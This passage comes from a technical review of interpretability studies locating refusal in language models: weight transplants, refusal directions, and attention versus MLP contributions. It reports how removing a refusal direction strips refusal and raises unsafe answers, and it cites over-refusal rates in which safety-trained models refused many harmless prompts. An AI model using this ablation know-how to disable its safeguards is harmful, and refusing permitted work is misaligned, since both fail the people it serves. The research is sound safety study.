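| Pair | Benchmark (30 prompts each) | Attention-only refusals | MLP-only refusals |
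|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 |
| Qwen | SGXSTest | 2 | 17 |
| Qwen | AdvBench | 10 | 27 |
| Llama | TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 |
| Llama | SGXSTest | 0 | 4 |
| Llama | AdvBench | 0 | 17 |

Zong and colleagues report that MLP transplants recover at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention transplants, a figure based on the narrowest gap, 27 against 10. They then repeated the experiment on the Qwen pair with 100 new harmful prompts, filtered in the same way. The MLP-only hybrid refused 61 and the attention-only hybrid refused 8, a gap much too large to be due to chance.

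The ratio doesn't show how many refusals were not recovered. On SGXSTest, the Llama pair's MLP weights recovered only 4 of 30 refusals. On the 100 prompts, the two hybrids refused a combined 69 times, so at least 31 prompts got no refusal from either. That number rises to 39 if the MLP-only hybrid also refused all eight prompts that the attention-only hybrid refused. The model probably needs the trained weights of both components to refuse most of these prompts. Some refusals could depend on parts that neither hybrid received, such as the embeddings. Others may be due to chance, because the models sampled their answers with some randomness and might not repeat a refusal.

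The same hybrids also show roughly what happens when safety training is undone in one component. The MLP-only hybrid, which is the aligned model with its attention weights reset to their unaligned values, lost 39 of 100 refusals. The hybrid with the MLP weights reset instead lost 92. Training's changes to the MLP layers mattered more, but a good part of this model's refusal also depended on its changes to attention.

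Transplanting the MLP weights also transferred over-refusal. On 100 harmless prompts, the MLP-only hybrid refused 33 and the attention-only hybrid refused 2. These prompts had also been filtered to ones that RealSafe-R1-7B refused, so 33% is not the rate to expect on ordinary questions. Over-refusal was already common in RealSafe-R1-7B. Zhang and colleagues report that it fully refused 88.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, compared with 8.4% before safety training.

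The Llama pair's MLP-only hybrid refused none of the five harmless TwinPrompt prompts that passed the filter, and 3 of 18 on SGXSTest. These samples are too small to tell whether its refusals are more selective.

### Layers 8 to 11

To find out which MLP layers mattered most, Zong and colleagues divided them into blocks of four. They transplanted each block alone, then ran a greedy search, which starts with the block that recovers the most refusals and keeps adding whichever remaining block helps most. The block containing layers 8 to 11 (counting from zero) was picked first in all six searches, one for each combination of pair and benchmark. On the 100 prompts, it recovered 13 refusals, compared with 11 for the next best block.

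The margins were very small. In four of the six searches, this block recovered only one more refusal than the next-best block (7 to 6, 10 to 9, 2 to 1 and 1 to 0). In the other two, it tied with other blocks and won on a tie-break, which counted safe answers that weren't refusals. In one of those ties, no block recovered any refusals.

Another of their experiments gives some idea of how noisy these counts are. They took the block orders found on the three harmful benchmarks and tested each on 30 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. Once all seven blocks are added, the three hybrids have identical weights, yet in the Qwen pair the hybrids refused 3, 3 and 6 prompts. A lead of one refusal therefore means little. The agreement among six searches is stronger evidence, although the three searches within each pair aren't independent, because they use the same two models.

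Zong and colleagues describe these layers as mid-network, but they are in the first half of both models. When the team transplanted whole halves, including attention, the second half recovered more refusals in the Qwen pair (44 out of 100, compared with 24 for the first half), while the first half recovered more in the Llama pair (30 out of 90, compared with 2 for the second half). Layers 8 to 11 may well be the best single place to look in both models, but most of the Qwen pair's refusal seems to come from other layers.

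The blocks also did not combine additively. As the greedy search on the 100 prompts added blocks, refusals rose from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, then fell to 61 when the seventh and last block was added. Refusals also dropped at some point in five of the six smaller searches. The largest drop for the Qwen pair was from 24 to 19 out of 30. Zong and colleagues conclude that an aligned block can help or hurt depending on which others are already there.

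That may be right, but the drop from 64 to 61 is weak evidence for it. A greedy search picks the highest score among several candidates at each step, which favours lucky results. Only one candidate remains at the last step, so its score gets no such boost, and we would expect a small fall even if the last block did nothing.

The Llama pair gives better evidence that blocks interact, though in the opposite direction. On TwinPrompt, its eight blocks recovered 3 refusals in total when transplanted one at a time and 21 when transplanted together. On AdvBench, the figures were 1 and 17. Single-block tests alone would have suggested that this model's MLP layers held almost none of its refusal, much as single-layer tests missed most of the MLP effect on factual recall in LLaDA-8B.

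Yu and colleagues repeatedly searched the same Llama-3-8B checkpoint for a small set of MLP neurons that could produce refusals without the rest. The sets from independent searches overlapped by only 26% on average. A search may therefore find only one of several possible sets, which is a reason not to treat any one set of layers or neurons as *the* location of refusal. The searches excluded attention heads, so the result doesn't help compare them with MLP layers.

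### How much of the gap is size?

The MLP transplant is the larger of the two, and the imbalance is greater in the Qwen pair than in the Llama pair. The Qwen models have the same dimensions as Qwen2.5-7B. *Reviser* (2026) lists these as a stream width of 3,584, an MLP width of 18,944 and a combined key or value width of 512. For each layer, this gives

attention: 2 × 3,584² + 2 × 3,584 × 512 = 29.4 million weights

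MLP: 3 × 3,584 × 18,944 = 203.7 million weights

so MLPs have 87% of the total. Over 28 layers, attention has 0.82 billion weights and the MLPs have 5.70 billion, which matches the figure in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026). The MLP transplant was 6.9 times as large as the attention transplant and recovered 7.6 times as many refusals. Weight for weight, there is hardly any difference.

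The results also happen to contain a rough size-matched comparison, because one block of four MLP layers has almost exactly as many weights as the attention in all 28 layers. Half the network, attention included, likewise matches four MLP blocks:

| Copied into the unaligned Qwen model | Weights | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All attention | 822 million | 8 |
| One block of four MLP layers | 815 million | 4 to 13 |
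| First half of the network | 3.26 billion | 24 |
| Second half of the network | 3.26 billion | 44 |
| Four MLP blocks chosen by greedy search | 3.26 billion | 52 |
| All MLP layers | 5.70 billion | 61 |

The average MLP block recovered between 7 and 8 refusals, about the same as attention. On the three smaller benchmarks combined, attention recovered 17 out of 90 and the average MLP block about 13. The four blocks from the greedy search beat the second half of the network, but the search had selected them by their scores on these same prompts.

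Size explains less in the Llama pair, where the MLPs recovered 8.4 times as many refusals as attention with 4.2 times as many weights. But two MLP blocks chosen by greedy search, which together are slightly larger than all the attention weights, recovered only 7 of 90 refusals, compared with 5 for attention. Because this model's blocks have far more effect together than separately, a larger transplant can recover disproportionately more refusals.

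Transplanting the MLP weights transferred most of the refusal that training had added. Whatever the reason, this matters when deciding which weights to protect from damage. The experiments don't show that MLP weights are better suited to refusal than attention weights.

These size matches are imperfect because the attention transplant is spread over the whole network, while a block is confined to four adjacent layers. Zong and colleagues did not run a cleaner control, which would copy about 2,700 randomly chosen MLP neurons out of the 18,944 in each layer to match the number of weights in attention.

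*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) did use random controls, but for medical knowledge instead of refusal. One of its two model pairs was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model built from Qwen. Copying the medical model's MLP weights into Qwen reproduced 102% of the improvement on medical questions, and copying the attention weights reproduced 34%. Copying randomly selected matrices with as many weights as the MLPs reproduced 112% on average. The study concludes that MLP layers do well largely because they contain so much of the weight update.

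This control is less informative than it looks because attention has so few weights in this model. Any selection as large as the MLPs must include at least 86% of the MLP weights, so the control is nearly the same transplant with a few attention weights swapped in. The result counts against the idea that the MLPs form a special, self-contained site, but it can't show that attention weights would work as well as the same number of MLP weights.

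There is evidence that they would not, at least when a model is learning something new. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set added to them. On Llama-3.1-8B, training 0.24 billion added weights in the MLP layers worked better than training 0.25 billion in attention, and training both brought no further benefit over the MLP layers alone. The training data covered instruction following and reasoning, though. The experiment also shows where training works well when researchers restrict it to one component, and ordinary training may spread its changes differently.

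Counting weights also ignores how much each one changed, and copying a matrix that training barely changed has little effect. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) measured these changes for its own safety-training method. Relative to their original size, the MLP gate and up matrices changed most, especially in deeper layers, while the attention matrices stayed comparatively stable. If RealSafe-R1-7B changed in the same way, its attention weights recovered their eight refusals with a rather small change, and a comparison that matched the transplants by amount of change would favor attention more.

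### Stored in the weights, or used at run time

Zong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, used prompts selected to bring out the contrast, and ran the 100-prompt check on only one pair. They also say that the transplants show where safety-relevant information is stored, but not how the model computes a refusal, which they leave to methods such as activation patching.

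The two can come apart, as in the "Nobel" example, where the model still needed a head that training had not changed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, looked for the same split in instruction following. They transplanted individual heads and MLP neurons from a trained model into its base model, and scored each one by how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

effect = (score with one component transplanted − base score) / (trained score − base score)

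The score measures how closely the model's internal state matches a direction associated with following the instruction. Comparing these results with activation patching suggested that early components held much of the trained change, while attention heads in the middle layers gathered the resulting signal and passed it on. If refusal works similarly, attention heads could be essential to it even though transplanting their weights recovers little of the behavior.

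### Does the training method change the answer?

The two aligned models were trained differently, so the training method may affect which components matter. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three methods by applying each to the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, which produced nine models. The first method, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers. The second is a version of the first that adds written reasoning about whether the request is safe. The third, ORPO, is a form of preference training that gives the model a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt.

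Instead of transplanting weights, they patched one component's activation at a time from a harmless prompt into a harmful one, then measured how far the balance between refusal and compliance words shifted. An effect of 1 means that this one replacement made the model respond as it does to the harmless prompt. A negative effect means that the component had been holding refusal back. The component with the largest effect in each model, positive or negative, was:

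| Model | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head 25, layer 30 | MLP, layer 31 | MLP, layer 29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MLP, layer 40 | MLP, layer 39 | MLP, layer 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | MLP, layer 32 | MLP, layer 31 | MLP, layer 32 |

Nguyen and colleagues describe the Llama results as a shift in dominance from attention heads to MLPs. After plain fine-tuning, head 25 had the largest effect, at −0.33. With reasoning added, the effect of the MLP in layer 31 reached +0.90, while that of head 25 weakened to −0.20. After ORPO, head 25's effect weakened further to −0.15, and the effect was spread over several MLP layers.

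The result is evidence that an attention head can strongly influence whether the model refuses. It doesn't show that heads were producing the refusals, because head 25 suppresses refusal.

The other two models had no such shift. In Qwen3-8B, MLP layers dominated under all three methods. In Gemma-2-9B, an MLP also always ranked first, but after plain fine-tuning and ORPO nearly every tested component had a similar effect, between 0.24 and 0.47, and the ranking changed a good deal with resampled prompts. With reasoning, MLP layers dominated refusal in all three models, but the strongest MLP promoted refusal in Llama and suppressed it in the other two.

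Size is a problem for this comparison too, because it compares whole MLP layers with single heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, one MLP layer has more than 130 times as many weights as one head, so it's not surprising that an MLP came first in eight of the nine models. Patching all the heads in a layer together would have been fairer. Nguyen and colleagues also tested components only in the five layers with the strongest effects, mostly late ones. They left out early layers, reasoning that effects there probably reflect ideas about harm learned in pretraining. Their experiment therefore isn't evidence for or against the importance of layers 8 to 11.

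The Llama shift is also hard to attribute to the training method alone. ORPO needs rejected answers, so those models trained on a different set of prompts. The three Llama models also differed in how well they refused. Harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark, many of them written as jailbreaks, succeeded 34% of the time after plain fine-tuning, 7% after fine-tuning with reasoning, and 1% after ORPO. MLP layers may matter more in models that refuse more reliably.

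The one case where attention heads dominated, Llama after plain fine-tuning, seems to conflict with the transplant results. The aligned model in Zong and colleagues' Llama pair also came from supervised fine-tuning, yet transplanting its MLP weights recovered 42 refusals out of 90, while transplanting its attention weights recovered only 5. Both results could be correct, since transplanting a head that suppresses refusal probably would not add refusals. Head 25 also had the same suppressive effect after all three kinds of training, which suggests that it may date from pretraining. If so, a transplant would not reveal its effect. Nguyen and colleagues have released their nine models, so researchers could test this by transplanting attention and MLP weights from each into its base model.

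## How the refusal direction is assembled

Weight transplants show where safety training changed a model, but not which components push it towards refusing while it reads a request. To find them, researchers often start with a single direction in the residual stream and work back to the components that wrote along it.

### A direction that controls refusal

The method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). It starts by running a chat model on harmful and harmless instructions and recording the residual stream *x* at layer *l* and token position *i*. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

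r(l, i) = mean of x(l, i) on harmful prompts − mean of x(l, i) on harmless prompts

The position is usually one of the fixed tokens between the user's request and the reply. By then the model has processed the whole request but has not generated any of the reply.

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the refusal direction *r* is necessary and sufficient for refusal. When they removed the part of every activation along *r*, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful instructions that they had nearly always refused. Adding *r* to the activations on harmless instructions made the models refuse those instructions.

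Neither test identifies the components that produce the direction. The stream at layer *l* is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added, so *r* is a sum as well:

r = r(embedding) + Σ ( r(attention, k) + r(MLP, k) ), summed over layers k before l

Here r(attention, k) is the average output of the attention in layer *k* on harmful prompts minus its average output on harmless ones, and r(MLP, k) is the same for the MLP. A difference of 10 units along *r* could come from one attention layer adding all 10, twenty components adding half a unit each, or an attention layer adding 14 and an MLP adding −4. Removing the direction from the residual stream cancels all these contributions at once, so it doesn't show which components made them.

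The subtraction also captures anything else that differs between the two sets of prompts, such as their topics. In some models the direction represents more than refusal. When Siu and colleagues removed it from the output of every component below a chosen layer in Phi4-Mini, a small Microsoft model, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 22 percentage points. Three other models lost less than 2 points.

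### One direction or several

Later work has found that refusal involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of refusal across languages, describes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness along a different direction from refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were similar to each other, but they differed from the directions for refusals where the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. Steering along any of the 11 directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

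The share of refusal that one direction accounts for also varies by model. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed that direction from the weights of three models. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B.

In OLMo-3, removing the direction from the residual stream at layer 16 alone unexpectedly raised refusals from 62 to 78 out of 100, with 33 requests switching from compliance to refusal and 17 switching the other way. Later layers may have written the direction back into the stream, which would explain why the model still refused, but not why it refused more often. The direction strongly affects refusal, but removing it at a single layer doesn't reliably reduce refusals.

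Safety training seems to create most of this direction. OLMo-3's developer, Ai2, publishes versions of the model from different stages of training, so Reblitz-Richardson could compute the same kind of direction in the base model. Its cosine similarity to the final model's direction was only 0.155, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Random directions with similar statistics rarely exceed about half that value, so the base model had at most a weak precursor.

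Siu and colleagues argue that the direction also lines up with the coordinate axes of the residual stream, but their figures are close to what a random direction would give. In the four models, 51% to 54% of the coordinates account for 95% of the direction's squared length, and intervening on those alone keeps most of the effect. For a long list of random numbers from a normal distribution, the share is about 55%.

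Their control experiment doesn't add much. They randomly rotated the direction, kept the same number of its largest coordinates, and found that the resulting direction had almost no effect on refusal. But a randomly rotated direction is a random direction, so we would expect it to fail whichever coordinates they kept.

### The components that matter when the direction is removed

Siu and colleagues provide better evidence on which components write the direction. They studied Gemma2-2B, Qwen3-4B, Phi4-Mini and Mistral-Small-3.2 (24 billion parameters). For each model, they chose the layer where removing the direction from the stream affected refusal most, which was near the middle of the network. They then examined all 27 to 39 upstream components per model, consisting of the embedding and the attention layer and MLP from each earlier layer.

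They removed the direction from the outputs of individual components before those outputs joined the stream. They wanted to find a small set of components for which this worked about as well as intervening on the stream itself. Because 39 components form about 550 billion possible sets, they started with all 39 and eliminated components in two stages.

The first stage measured how far the stream still pointed along *r* on harmful prompts. At each step, the search dropped the component that made the least difference, as long as the remaining set kept 95% of the full reduction. The second stage instead measured the effect on the model's answers, and continued dropping components until any further removal would have reduced that effect by more than 5 percentage points.

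| Model | Upstream components | Attention layers kept | MLP layers kept | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 27 | 5 | 8 | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39 | 4 | 7 | 90.9% |
| Phi4-Mini | 29 | 2 | 9 | 96.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 35 | 2 | 8 | 100.5% |

The sets contain 28% to 48% of the upstream components, mostly MLPs. Across the four models, the search kept 32 of 63 MLP layers but only 13 of 63 attention layers. It compared whole MLP layers with whole attention layers, not with single heads.

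Siu and colleagues call these sets sufficient, meaning sufficient to reproduce the intervention, which weakens refusal. The experiment shows that refusal mostly fails when the writes along *r* from a set's components are missing, but not that those components could produce a refusal without the others.

They also tried the reverse, removing the direction only from the components that the search had excluded. This had an effect of 1.6% in Gemma2-2B and 3.3% in Phi4-Mini, but 17.8% in Mistral-Small-3.2 and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B, so the last two models seem to have more redundancy.

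A search that tested components one at a time would have failed because of redundancy among them. At the start of the second stage, leaving any single component out of the intervention made almost no difference in any of the models. The search could identify the important components only after it had removed others that could substitute for them.

The exact membership of the sets is less certain than their general makeup. At more than half of the steps in the second stage, two or more components were practically tied. When Siu and colleagues broke these ties at random, the four resulting sets for Phi4-Mini shared only 8 components, and 9 others appeared in some sets but not all. A separate rerun with the original settings gave identical sets for two models and similar ones for the other two. MLPs still outnumbered attention layers in all four.

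### A large write that barely separates harmful from harmless

When Siu and colleagues measured how much each component contributes to the direction, the result seemed to favour attention. Because *r* is a sum, each component's share of it is

share(c) = r(c) · r / (r · r)

where r(c) is the difference between the component's average outputs on harmful and harmless prompts. The shares of all upstream components add up to one. In every model, the largest single contributions came from attention layers, while the MLPs made smaller contributions spread over many layers.

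Their separate measurements on harmful and harmless prompts suggest why. The MLPs' outputs generally pointed towards refusal, about as much on harmless prompts as on harmful ones. Several attention layers' outputs pointed towards refusal on harmful prompts but were neutral or pointed away from it on harmless ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that MLPs push constantly towards refusal and that attention adjusts this push according to the request.

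A made-up example shows how this could reconcile the two results. Suppose one MLP layer and one attention layer write the following amounts along the refusal direction, and the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 5.5:

| | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Attention layer | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 6.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 |

The model refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one. The MLP layer supplies five-sixths of the push towards refusal on the harmful prompt, but only 12% of the difference in that push between the two prompts (0.2 out of 1.7), and attention supplies the other 88%.

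Removing the MLP's write lowers the total on the harmful prompt to 1.0 and stops the refusal, even though the MLP barely distinguishes the prompts. Removing attention's write lowers the total to 5.0, which also stops the refusal. A search based on removal would therefore find both components important, and might well rank the MLP higher because its write is larger.

Replacing each write in turn with its average on harmless prompts would separate the two roles. Setting the MLP's write to 4.8 would give a total of 5.8, and the model would still refuse. Setting attention's write to −0.5 would give a total of 4.5, and the model would comply. The same test on the real models would show how much of the MLPs' importance comes from a constant contribution.

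Real models are more complicated, since an MLP's output depends on what attention has already written, and refusal may not have a sharp threshold. The evidence for a constant push also consists of cosine similarities, which measure the angle of a component's output but not its size. Still, the explanation fits another result. The components that the search kept account for only 50% to 63% of *r*, yet removing their writes has almost the full effect on refusal, so a component's share of *r* evidently doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing its write.

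In Qwen3-4B, MLP layers 12 and 14 have negative shares, which Siu and colleagues interpret as writing against refusal. Yet leaving either out of the intervention made it around 10 percentage points less effective. A negative share only means that the component writes less along *r* on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, which may explain this result. An MLP that wrote 3.0 along *r* on harmful prompts and 3.4 on harmless ones would have a negative share while pushing towards refusal on both.

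A constant push from MLPs would also fit the transplant results for the Qwen pair, where MLP weights carried over far more over-refusal than attention weights did. If the new MLP weights increased the push towards refusal on every prompt, some harmless requests would cross the refusal threshold too. Nobody has yet checked whether this happened in that model.

### The write just before the reply in OLMo-3

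Reblitz-Richardson measured contributions to the refusal direction in OLMo-3 more finely, down to individual attention heads, at a token just before the reply begins. This model rescales each component's output before adding it to the residual stream. Ignoring the rescaling gave a total about three times too large, while including it matched the true total almost exactly.

MLPs contributed 38% of the write along the refusal direction, and attention contributed most of the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, which needs no such correction, the MLP share was 30%. In the transplants, by contrast, MLP weights recovered far more refusals than attention weights did.

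In OLMo-3, head 23 in layer 16 wrote more than twice as much along the refusal direction as any other head. Reblitz-Richardson also scored how specific each head's write was to that direction, compared with the small set of directions in which activations vary at that token. Head 23 accounted for 11.7% of the total specificity, the top ten heads for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. One of the top ten pushed against refusal.

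In this model, about 88% of the specificity lies in heads other than head 23, which is a reasonable first candidate for a safety head. This is evidence against a small refusal circuit, in which a few heads would account for most of the total. Reblitz-Richardson also examined what each of the top ten heads reads from the residual stream. None of them mainly reads the harm direction or moral content more generally, so they don't simply copy a signal for harm.

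The analysis ranks individual attention heads but gives a single figure for all the MLPs, because Reblitz-Richardson had decided beforehand that a breakdown by heads would be adequate if the MLPs contributed less than half. We therefore can't tell whether the MLPs' 38% comes from one layer or a dozen, or how specific it is to refusal. The figure measures only direct contributions, so it also leaves out any MLP that only prepared what a head later copied.

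### Refusal in a model without attention

If refusal depended on attention heads in particular, a model without any should lack a refusal direction. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested this on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. Such a model doesn't look back at earlier tokens. Each layer instead maintains a running state *h*, which it updates at every token:

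h(t) = exp(Δ(t) A) h(t−1) + Δ(t) B(t) x(t)

y(t) = C(t) h(t) + D x(t)

The state carries information forward from earlier tokens. The step size Δ, *B* and *C* depend on the current token, while *A* and *D* are fixed after training. Δ controls how much of the current token enters the state, *B* controls what goes into the state, and *C* controls what comes out. The layer adds its output to a residual stream, as a transformer's components do.

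Falcon-Mamba still has a refusal direction. A probe on a layer's output separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.99, even when the two sets matched in length and structure. A probe given only such surface features scored 0.54, close to guessing. When Bosco and Srinivasan removed the model's own refusal direction, its rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 10.5% to 41.5%.

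They then asked whether different architectures share the same refusal direction. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with Falcon-Mamba, with the recurrent model RWKV-6, and with Zamba2, a hybrid that combines state-space layers with occasional attention layers. For each pair, they ran both models on the same prompts, found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations, and used it to map Llama's refusal direction into the other model. As a control, they applied the same rotation to a random direction.

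| Model and component | Unsafe answers before | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, layer output | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6, recurrent output | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the models share one representation of refusal, because a rotation can't create a direction that wasn't there. This seems too strong, since a rotation can turn any direction into any other, and they fitted this one to harmful and harmless prompts. If the difference between those prompts is prominent in both models, the best rotation will tend to line up one model's difference with the other's, whatever else the models have in common.

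Some of their other evidence is harder to explain this way. They left out one category of harm at a time and tested whether a harm probe transferred from Llama to Falcon-Mamba could still recognise it. The transferred probe did well and badly on the same categories as Falcon-Mamba's own probe. The two models therefore seem to share some finer structure in how they represent harm, beyond a single dividing line.

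Falcon-Mamba has no attention heads, but its own refusal direction affects refusal, so refusal doesn't require attention. It probably does require some way of moving information between tokens, which every model in the study has.

The result applies equally to MLPs, because Falcon-Mamba has no separate MLP layers either. Each of its layers both carries information forward and transforms it. The experiment therefore can't show how a transformer divides these two functions between attention and MLP layers, or that a transformer could refuse without its attention layers.

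Zamba2 has both state-space and attention layers, so it allows a more direct comparison. Removing the refusal direction from the state-space outputs had a very large effect, while removing it from the attention outputs had a small effect that could be due to chance. But only some of Zamba2's layers have attention, so the attention intervention was much smaller.

Bosco and Srinivasan also compared attention and MLPs in ordinary transformers. They computed a refusal direction from the outputs of each and added it back to strengthen refusal against a jailbreak. In Mistral-7B, the MLP version cut the jailbreak's success rate from 100% to zero, while the attention version cut it only to 85%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two versions cut it from 27.5% to 2.5% and zero, respectively.

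The gap in Mistral depends heavily on how strongly the direction is applied. With different settings, the attention version lowered the success rate from 98% to 14%. The comparison still shows that MLP outputs contain a usable refusal direction, presumably built from information that attention gathered in earlier layers.

### Expert layers that write refusal while attention opposes it

Attention can work against refusal in the last layers of a network. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and several Indian languages. Each of its 19 layers except the first has 128 small MLPs, called experts.

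Two methods measured what each layer contributed when the model refused. Direct attribution counts how much a layer's output adds to the score of refusal words. The second multiplies the output by the gradient of that score, which is how fast the score changes as the output changes. The product estimates how much the score would fall without the output, including effects that pass through later components. This estimate assumes that the score changes in proportion to the output, which may not hold when a large output is removed entirely.

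The gradient method gave contributions near zero for every layer except the last, where the experts contributed +9.5 towards refusal and attention contributed −8.9. Direct attribution gave the same signs for the last layer but smaller values, +2.5 and −2.0, and it gave −3.0 for the experts one layer earlier. Kompella and Mahajan relied more on the gradient method because the direct contributions partly cancelled one another.

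One experiment halved attention's output in the final layer to test whether attention opposes refusal there. If it does, the model should refuse more often with that output reduced. The model refused 54% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, and newly refused only 1 of 35 harmless ones. Removing the four heads that seemed most responsible had no such effect, although many of those answers ended before the model had either refused or begun to comply. The opposition may come from many heads together.

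The same arrangement appeared in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model with 48 layers. By the gradient method, the experts in its last layer, the main writer, contributed +10.2, and attention seven layers earlier contributed −10.2. Direct attribution missed almost all of the attention contribution, probably because this attention layer affects refusal through later layers, and direct attribution ignores such indirect effects.

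These results resemble the result for head 25 in Llama-3.1-8B, which suppressed refusal after all three kinds of safety training. They are compatible with the finding that attention provides the main signal separating harmful from harmless requests, because Siu and colleagues studied components up to about the middle of the network, while Kompella and Mahajan found the opposition near the end.

The experiment on Sarvam-30B shows that the model doesn't need its final attention layer to write a refusal, and that this layer's usual output makes a refusal less likely. The experts still depend on information that earlier attention layers have gathered, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could refuse without any attention layers.

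## From recognising harm to writing a refusal

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. Sarvam-30B does this more often in Indian languages than in English, although Kompella and Mahajan found that it represents harm in much the same way across these languages. They computed a harm direction for each language from the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts. In the middle of the network, these directions had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.95. The English direction was 50% to 70% longer than the others, so weaker recognition of harm in Indian languages may explain part of the difference in how often the model answers harmful requests.

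The change in the residual stream that accompanies a refusal is a separate signal from the harm direction. It grew towards the last layer and was nearly at right angles to the harm direction throughout. The two signals are still connected. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 for every token the model generated, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones.

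Harmfulness recognition is information inside the model that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Refusal writing is the change a component makes that pushes the output towards refusal words. Weng and colleagues measured how attention and MLP layers contribute to each in 18 pairs of base and instruct models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

### Measuring recognition and writing

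Their prompts came from JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful requests with harmless ones of similar structure. They took all measurements just before the first word of the reply in the instruct models and at the last token of the prompt in the base models.

To measure recognition, they trained one linear probe on each layer's attention update and another on its MLP update:

p(harmful) = σ(w · u + b), where u is the update a or m

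The function σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. Weng and colleagues trained the probes on 70 pairs of prompts and computed their AUC on the other 30. They also measured how much each update improved a probe on the stream itself, which they call the separability gain:

gain(attention) = AUC[x + a] − AUC[x]

gain(MLP) = AUC[x + a + m] − AUC[x + a]

The writing measure uses two lists of eight words. One contains refusal words such as "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", and the other contains compliance words such as "Sure", "Here" and "Step". The refusal evidence score compares the two lists at any depth in the network:

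RES(h) = log Σ exp z(r) − log Σ exp z(c)

Here *h* is the residual stream, and z(r) and z(c) are the logits that each refusal word and each compliance word would get if the model skipped its remaining layers and applied its final normalisation and unembedding straight away. This kind of early readout is known as a logit lens. A component's write is the change it makes to the score:

write(attention) = RES(x + a) − RES(x)

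write(MLP) = RES(x + a + m) − RES(x + a)

harm-selective write = average write on harmful prompts − average write on harmless prompts

If an MLP layer raises the score by 3 on harmful prompts and by 1 on harmless ones, its harm-selective write is 2.

Each write is measured from the score where the previous one ended, so the writes of all the layers add up to the final difference between harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention writes add up to −0.05 and the MLP writes to 12.32. The total of 12.27 means the odds of a refusal word over a compliance word are about 200,000 times higher on harmful prompts, as a geometric average. By this count, MLP layers supply the whole difference. But as in the "Nobel" circuit, the count leaves out what a head contributes by moving information that an MLP then uses.

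### Attention brings in the information first

In all 36 models, probes on attention updates separated harmful from harmless prompts better, on average across layers, than probes on MLP updates. The difference was largest in the early layers. Attention updates in those layers also made the two kinds of prompt easier to separate in the stream, while MLP updates had almost no effect or made them slightly harder to separate. MLP updates contained information about harmfulness, but it was probably already in the stream that the MLP layers received.

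This result is less surprising given the choice of token position. In the instruct models, the last token before the reply is part of the chat template and is the same for every prompt. Until the first attention layer runs, the residual stream at that position contains nothing about the request. MLP layers can't read from other positions, so any information about the request has to arrive through attention. Reblitz-Richardson makes a similar point about the path from moral content to the refusal decision, which has to pass through the heads that write to this token.

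Attention may also be copying information that MLP layers computed earlier. In a question about making a poison, an MLP layer could combine "make" and "poison" into something like "dangerous request" at the position of "poison", and a head could then copy the result to the end of the prompt. The probes would detect harmfulness in the attention update even though an MLP layer had computed it. To find out which component first recognises harm, researchers would need to probe the request's own tokens. In the factual recall experiments, the strongest MLP effects were at one such position, the last token of the subject.

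Attention's advantage over MLP layers is largest in the early layers, but its information about harm can be clearest much deeper in the model. For a later experiment, Weng and colleagues chose the attention layers whose probes performed best, which were layers 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, layers 18 to 21 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, and the last two of 40 layers in Qwen3-14B.

### What post-training adds

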